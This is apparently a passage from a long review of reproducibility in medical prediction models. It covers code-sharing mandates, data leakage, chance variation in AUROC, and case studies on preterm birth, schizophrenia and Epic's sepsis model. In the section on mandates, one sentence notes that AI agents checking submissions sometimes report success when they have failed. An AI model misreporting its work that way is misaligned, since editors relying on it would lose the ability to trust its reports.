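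Such differences could produce the whole gap. Suppose that computational teams share code for 40% of their papers and clinical teams for 10%, whichever checklist they cite. If computational teams wrote two-thirds of the papers citing TRIPOD+AI but only 6% of those citing TRIPOD, the code-sharing rates would be 30% and about 12%. The real groups are unlikely to differ this much, so the new checklist may explain part of the gap. But TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 version, which should no longer be used, so researchers who still cited only the old one in 2025 were probably less attentive to current practice in general. Researchers may also cite a checklist without completing it.

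Sharing rates differed even more between journals, from zero in 17 of 71 journals to 71.4% in *Nature Communications*, but small samples exaggerate this range. The *Nature Communications* figure is 10 papers out of 14, which is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 88%. If authors everywhere shared code for 12% of their papers, a journal with 11 papers would have none with shared code about a quarter of the time.

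The four journals with the highest rates of code sharing all give authors guidance on code, but they also attract computational researchers, who are more likely to have code ready to release. At *PLOS Medicine*, for example, 53% of 2025 articles shared code, by the publisher's count. The journal's new code policy began in 2026, so it cannot explain that rate. Earlier guidance may have helped, because the journal had already told authors that it expected code to be available.

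Journals with high rates of code sharing did not consistently have better repositories, so a rule that counts links can increase the number of links while the code remains hard to use.

Hamilton and colleagues provide more direct evidence about mandatory rules. They grouped articles by their journal's policy on data (not code). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Journal's data policy | Authors said the data were public | Data were actually public |
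|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sharing | 65% (36% to 88%) | 33% (5% to 69%) |
| Encouraged sharing | 17% (0% to 62%) | 8% (0% to 48%) |
| No policy | 17% (0% to 59%) | 4% (0% to 95%) |

Estimated sharing rates are higher under mandatory policies, while policies that only encourage sharing look little better than no policy. But each figure pools only two to six studies, and the intervals overlap so much that the true differences could be small. Compliance with mandatory policies ranged from 0% to 100% across journals, with a median of 40%. Where journals required authors to share on request, an estimated 21% of requests succeeded. Hamilton and colleagues recommend that policymakers audit compliance regularly, starting with whether the links work.

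Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern for code. Five of their eight journals required code sharing and three encouraged it, and the odds of sharing were 2.3 times as high under a requirement. Odds make the difference look larger than percentages would. An odds ratio of 2.3 could mean, for example, sharing rates of 57% and 37%. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a positive impact of journal policies, but a comparison of eight journals shows only an association.

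Studying one journal before and after a rule change avoids differences between journals. *PLOS Computational Biology* began requiring authors to share code for papers submitted after 30 March 2021. Cadwallader and colleagues used software to detect shared code in the journal's articles. They found it in 53% of papers published in 2019, 61% of those published in 2020, and 87% of the roughly 330 papers submitted after the rule took effect and published by March 2022.

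The rate was already rising before the rule. If it had kept rising by eight points a year, it would have reached about 69% in 2021 and 77% in 2022, so the rule may have added between 10 and 18 points. But two earlier years are weak evidence of a trend. The papers submitted after the rule were also those that got through review quickly, so the sample may not yet have included papers held up over missing code.

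This is the best evidence that a mandate works, although PLOS staff and the journal's editors ran the study. It comes from a field where over 99% of papers involve code and most authors already favoured sharing it. Clinical researchers start from a much lower rate of code sharing, so a mandate could have a larger effect on them, or they could resist it more.

### The case against mandates

One objection to requiring researchers to share code is the work involved, which already keeps many from sharing it voluntarily. *A survey of researchers’ code sharing and code reuse practices* lists lack of time, money and skills as barriers.

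Supporters of sharing requirements can reply that the minimum is small, since *PLOS Computational Biology* expects authors to release their code "however trivial or untidy". NIH applicants can also budget for preparing and documenting data, repository fees and staff time, according to Becker Medical Library's *Updated Resources for 2026 NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan Format*. But those budgets are for data, not code, and much medical research has no grant, so a doctor who analyses old records in the evenings would still do the extra work unpaid.

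Critics also argue that mandates produce empty compliance. *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026) cites a study of 1,792 manuscripts whose authors had pledged to share their data. When asked, 123 authors (6.8%) supplied it. In 2013 *The BMJ* began requiring a promise to share data on request for drug and device trials, and in 2015 it extended this to all trials, but Loder and colleagues admit that not all authors kept this promise.

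This is a strong argument against accepting promises to share data, and it is why *The BMJ* now requires deposit before publication. An editor can check a deposited file, but nobody can check a promise until someone asks for the data. A deposited repository can still be useless. Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a few journals test a dedicated role for verifying data and code, and warn that the cost needs careful evaluation. That cost has probably fallen, because an AI agent could try to run each submission on synthetic data and list what broke. Editors would need to check the agent's logs, since agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

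The most serious objection, raised by Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues, is that rigid mandates could exclude evidence from poorer countries and from institutions with few resources. A small hospital may have nobody who can write a README or use an archive. If its papers disappear from the journals that doctors read, doctors will learn less about its patients, and models will be tested on those patients less often. The steady number of rejections at *PLOS Computational Biology* does not rule out this kind of exclusion, because the journal cannot count researchers who never submitted, and most of its authors program for a living.

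Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend flexible rules together with training and access to repositories. Hamilton and colleagues cite evidence that most medical researchers use statistical software that can export a record of the analysis. Such a record would show how the team chose its patients, so even hospitals without programmers may have more to share than they realise.

Any exemption can also be used by researchers who simply prefer not to share. To address this, *PLOS Medicine* asks authors to declare legal, contractual or ethical restrictions when they submit, so that the journal can assess them. Journals can also keep the required steps easy. A small hospital can probably follow *The BMJ*'s rule, since it only has to upload its code as a supplementary file. *PLOS Medicine*'s rule should produce code that is easier to run, but it requires more work from the people least equipped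 to do it.

Deterring some researchers may even be useful. Loder and colleagues suggest that a code requirement might have stopped the fraudulent Surgisphere papers, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, from being submitted or accepted. This is speculation, as their wording makes clear, and a rule that covered only code would not have exposed invented patient records.

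## Whether a reproducible model works on new patients

Rerunning a study exactly cannot show whether its model works on other patients. The original analysis may contain a mistake that every rerun repeats, such as data leakage. Even a sound model may do worse at another hospital, where the patients, equipment or care differ. Its score will also vary by chance, especially if few of the new patients have the outcome.

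### How a leak produces the published score

Suppose the intensive-care model would have an AUROC of 0.75 if it used only first-day measurements, but the researchers forgot to remove the billing code that clerks enter after some deaths. The leak could raise the score to 0.85 in these steps:

1. The researchers export every patient's complete record, including entries that staff made after the stay.
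2. They split the 10,000 patients correctly, with nobody in both the training and the test data. The billing code is in both parts.
3. Every training patient with the code died, so the model learns to give anyone with the code a very high risk.
4. Of the 200 test patients who died, 80 have the code. The model ranks all 80 above all 1,800 survivors, which makes 144,000 correct pairs.
5. The other 120 patients who died form 216,000 pairs with the survivors. The model ranks 75% of these correctly, or 162,000.
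6. The total is 306,000 correct pairs out of 360,000, an AUROC of 0.85.

Doctors using the model on living patients would get only 0.75.

Researchers often make a similar mistake with diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that hospitals finalise these codes only after the stay ends. Using data from 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, they trained models to predict deaths in hospital from the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, possibly because staff record minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable.

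Ramadan and colleagues then checked 92 frequently cited MIMIC studies that predicted something about the current hospital stay. Of these, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although MIMIC's documentation warns against this. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 studies, so nobody knows how much the codes inflated each score. They recommend using only data that the hospital's system had already stored at the moment of prediction. Flags marking a diagnosis as "present on admission" are not safe either, because coders add them afterwards.

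A test on other databases may not expose this kind of leak. *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction using long-term sequential data in ICU patients* describes a model that relies mainly on diagnosis codes. Its developers trained it on MIMIC-IV and tested it on MIMIC-III and eICU. If they included codes from the stay whose outcome they were predicting, all three databases would contain the same leak. MIMIC-III is also a weak external test because it comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV.

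### Leakage in other fields

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types. The table gives an example of each for the intensive-care model.

| Type | What the researchers might do |
|---|---|
| No test set | Report the AUROC for the 8,000 patients they trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | Fill in missing blood pressures with the average of all 10,000 patients |
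| Choosing inputs on all the data | Pick the 20 laboratory tests most closely linked to death among all 10,000 patients, and then split them |
| Duplicates | Export some stays twice, so that one copy lands on each side of the split |
| Illegitimate inputs | Keep the billing code |
| Testing on the past | Train on patients from 2020 and test on patients from 2015 |
| Related patients | Put one stay of a patient in the training data and another in the test data |
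| Unrepresentative test patients | Leave out the borderline cases but claim that the model works for everyone |

The last type of leakage depends on what the researchers claim. If they test the model at one hospital and write that it works in intensive care generally, Kapoor and Narayanan would count this as leakage, although many people would call it a failure to generalise. If they claim only that it works at that hospital, there is no leakage of this type.

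Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that found leakage affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews covering 30 fields and 648 papers. These totals do not give the rate of leakage in science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Among the entries for medicine and radiology that state how many papers were reviewed, the share of papers with problems ranged from 20% (3 of 15) to 88% (21 of 24).

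The totals are probably also too low, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and could not see mistakes in the code. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code and data for four political-science papers on predicting civil wars, each of which reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression. All four had leaks. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

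Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the researchers also analysed the data correctly, which is stricter than The Turing Way's definition. They ask researchers to fill in a 21-question form, arguing for each type of data leakage that their model is free of it. Outsiders can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

### Eleven studies of preterm birth

Leakage can account for much of a published score. Researchers have tried to predict preterm birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of this dataset, many with nearly perfect results. They suspected that the same mistake had caused leakage in 11 of them.

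With only 38 preterm births to learn from, a model can score well while rarely predicting them. Many researchers therefore add artificial patients with preterm births, a practice called oversampling. A common method gives each artificial patient values between those of two similar real patients. For example, if two women who gave birth early have signal values of 2.0 and 2.4, an artificial patient might have 2.1.

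Adding artificial patients is legitimate if the researchers split the data first and add them only to the training part. If they oversample first, the woman with 2.0 may land in the test data while her near-copy with 2.1 is in the training data, so she is hardly a new patient for the model. Vandewiele and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 10,000 artificial cases, each with five random numbers and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. Oversampling before the split gave an AUROC of 0.95, while oversampling after it gave 0.48.

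They then rebuilt the 11 studies and tried both orders. The table shows five of the studies, by Fergus, Ren, Idowu, Ahmed and Jager and their co-authors.

| Study | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fergus (2013) | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| Ren (2015) | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Idowu (2015) | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
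| Ahmed (2016) | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Jager (2018) | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

With the steps in the right order, all 11 studies scored between 0.47 and 0.62. When Vandewiele and colleagues also searched for the best oversampling method, the highest score was 0.65.

They worked from the papers' descriptions, so they had to infer the mistake from the scores. The inference is convincing because they came close to the published results only by oversampling before splitting the data, even though they had filled gaps in the descriptions as favourably as they could. Outsiders can therefore sometimes find a leak without the original code if the data are public. But this reanalysis required code for more than fifty kinds of signal measurement, while a reader with the original scripts could have checked the order of two steps. Peer review had not caught the problem in any of the 11 studies, although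 one reviewer of the correction called such errors quite obvious.

### How much a score can vary by chance

A sound model will also score differently on each new group of patients. Suppose the intensive-care model has a true AUROC of 0.85, and another hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 died. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured AUROC and the true one:

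SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (D × S)}

Here A is the true AUROC, D the number of patients who died and S the number who survived. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates how often two randomly chosen patients who died both have a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates how often a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than both of two randomly chosen survivors.

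With A = 0.85, the three terms are 0.1275, 99 × 0.0166 = 1.65, and 899 × 0.0586 = 52.66, which add up to 54.44. Dividing by the 90,000 pairs gives 0.000605, and the square root of that, the standard error, is about 0.025. About 95% of such tests should give an AUROC within 1.96 standard errors of 0.85, or between 0.80 and 0.90, so a hospital that gets 0.81 has not failed to replicate the result.

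The precision depends mostly on the number of deaths, as long as there are many more survivors.

| New patients | Deaths | Standard error | Range for 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.025 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

The published 0.85 is itself an estimate from 200 deaths, with a standard error of about 0.017. A second hospital does not know the true value, so it has to allow for both errors. The standard error of the difference is √(0.025² + 0.017²), or about 0.03, so even 0.79 would be compatible with an equally good model. A result of 0.71 would not be, as it is more than four and a half standard errors away. (If the hospital retrains the model instead of using the original weights, the variation between training runs adds a little more.)

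A small test is also weak evidence that a model works. *Development and validation of a nutrition-integrated nomogram for predicting 28-day mortality* reports an external test on 120 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUROC was 0.823, which the researchers took as evidence of "strong cross-center reproducibility", but the 95% interval was 0.758 to 0.907, so the true value could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. A standard severity score got 0.790 on the same patients. Exactly 60 of the 120 had died, so the researchers may have deliberately chosen equal numbers of deaths and survivors, and a normal ward would have a different mix.

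### Predicting who will recover from schizophrenia

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether predictions about schizophrenia treatment carry over to new patients. It used data from five international drug trials, which had similar designs and measured symptoms on the same scale, and included 1,513 patients who had results after four weeks. From 217 pieces of information available at the start, the models predicted whether a patient's symptoms would be mild or absent four weeks later.

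The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of recovering patients the model classified correctly and the share of other patients it classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| On other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| On the patients of another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
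| On one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.60 is normal when a model is tested on patients who were not in its training data. The drop from 0.60 to 0.54 matters more, because most medical researchers test only within their own data and would have reported 0.60.

Chekroud and colleagues offered three explanations. The patients may have been too different, since one trial enrolled teenagers, another older adults, and a third people in their first episode. The trials may not have recorded the information that matters, such as the patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of how each trial was run. They found little evidence that models transferred reliably even between the most similar trials.

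In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that 217 inputs were too many for so few patients. A model with many useless inputs finds chance patterns in them that disappear in new patients. To test this, they pooled 18 trials from the same data archive and drew training and test patients at random, which removed any systematic difference between the two groups. They used 33 inputs, then repeated the test with columns of random numbers added. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.54 for the type of regression Chekroud and colleagues had used, and from 0.61 to 0.53 for a random forest. Useless inputs alone were therefore enough to produce scores as poor as those in the original study.

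They also trained a combination of five models on 4,384 patients, and it scored 0.68 on three trials they had kept aside. This is their most trustworthy result. The scores within the 18 trials may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the models on all 18 and chose the 33 inputs partly from preliminary analyses. But all the trials tested one of two closely related drugs, so the result may not hold for other drugs.

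The reply shows that differences between trials are not needed to explain the failure, though they may still matter. This is consistent with *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, in which researchers trained models on two separate groups of 594 and 323 patients and tested them on the group not used for training. Balanced accuracy for remission was 63.5% to 65.7%, close to the 62.4% to 69% within each group. Predictions of recovery from schizophrenia can probably carry over to other groups of patients, but their accuracy is modest. A balanced accuracy of 0.68 means that the model is wrong about roughly one patient in three.

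Both sides of this argument depended on shared patient data. The trial data came from the Yale Open Data Access project, which gives researchers access to records from more than 246 clinical trials.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between the studies' results (heterogeneity index 99.7%). According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly below the 0.5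 expected from guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors prescribe these when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion. Such a model can look accurate without providing new information, and its accuracy depends on how quickly the doctors at each hospital act.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. They compared the hospitals at the score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

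| Health system | Median visit | AUROC (95% interval) | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.9 days | 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 1.25 days | 0.85 (0.85 to 0.86) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.2 days | 0.90 (0.90 to 0.91) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.2 days | 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) | 35 | 20% |

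The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version scored higher at every one. The new version also did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) when Wong and colleagues compared it with the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so its predictions did more than follow the doctors' suspicions.

The intervals extend only about 0.01 on each side, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.92 is not due to chance. Much of it may come from the mix of patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same version in one group of Massachusetts hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 among emergency patients who went home, and 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. Patients who are easy to rank raise the AUROC, so a health system that sees many minor complaints gets a higher score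 from an equally good model. This matches the table, where the two systems with the shortest visits have the highest scores.

The definition of sepsis makes a similar difference. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of predictions for 198,494 visits with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition used for public-health monitoring, 0.89 under the one used in most research and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reports. Two hospitals could therefore report 0.85 and 0.94 for identical performance. To compare results, a hospital needs both the model and the code that defines the outcome.

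AUROC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. At Michigan, MetroHealth's alarm threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of cases. In the intensive-care study that used diagnosis codes, 19.1% of MIMIC-IV patients died, compared with 9.5% of eICU patients. A model trained on MIMIC-IV could therefore give eICU patients about twice their true risk. Hospitals can often fix this by adjusting the predictions to their own death rate, without retraining the model.

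Good rankings do not show that a model helps patients either. At Michigan, 87% of the visits that the sepsis model flagged were false alarms. Beam and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little evidence that machine learning benefits patients, and that there is probably no substitute for randomised trials.

### One model for every hospital, or one for each

Researchers disagree about how well a model should have to work outside the setting where it was developed. McDermott and colleagues advise against testing a model on a single dataset, and criticise health researchers because only about 23% of their papers used more than one. They want hospitals to pool anonymous records so that researchers can test models in several places.

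Futoma and colleagues call broad generalisability a myth. They argue that a model should work where and when doctors use it, and that failing at a distant hospital is no reason to reject it. Wu and colleagues cite this argument with approval. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model cannot be validated once and for all, because each test covers one group of patients at one time.

These views lead to different priorities for sharing. McDermott and colleagues want a particular model tested in many places, which requires sharing its weights and the code that applies them.

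For local performance, the training code is more useful, because each hospital can fit a model to its own patients. Epic's second version already works this way in Massachusetts. Dutta and colleagues explain that the company supplied the model's design, inputs and settings, and the hospitals trained it on about 250,000 of their own visits. A small hospital would have too few sepsis cases to do this. If 2.9% of its visits involved sepsis, as in Massachusetts, 5,000 visits would include only about 145 cases. It would do better by adjusting someone else's weights.

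It is unclear how much local training helps. The second version of Epic's model performed better than the first at all four sites Wong and colleagues studied, but Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed other design flaws. Performance still varied between sites after local tuning.

If hospitals must keep validating a model, they need numbered versions of its weights, so that they know which one they are testing, and the code that selects the patients, defines the outcome and calculates the scores. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline over five and a half months, but care and patients can change much more over several years. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using Epic's second version and more than 100 still had the first, so a test of one version would not help hospitals that run the other.

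Futoma and colleagues are right that a hospital should care most about its own patients and test any model on them before use. Tests at other hospitals are also valuable. Epic's first model performed poorly at several hospitals, which gave others a good reason to check it. A test elsewhere can also expose data leakage that depends on one hospital's routines and would recur in a purely local test.

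Researchers should release both the weights and the training code if they can, because together they help explain a disappointing result. Suppose the second hospital tests the original intensive-care weights and gets 0.71. If it then uses the same code to train a new model on its own patients and gets 0.84, the method works there but the original model does not suit its patients. If the new model also gets about 0.71, deaths may be harder to predict at that hospital, or the original 0.85 may have been too high. The hospital could then check the training code for a leak.
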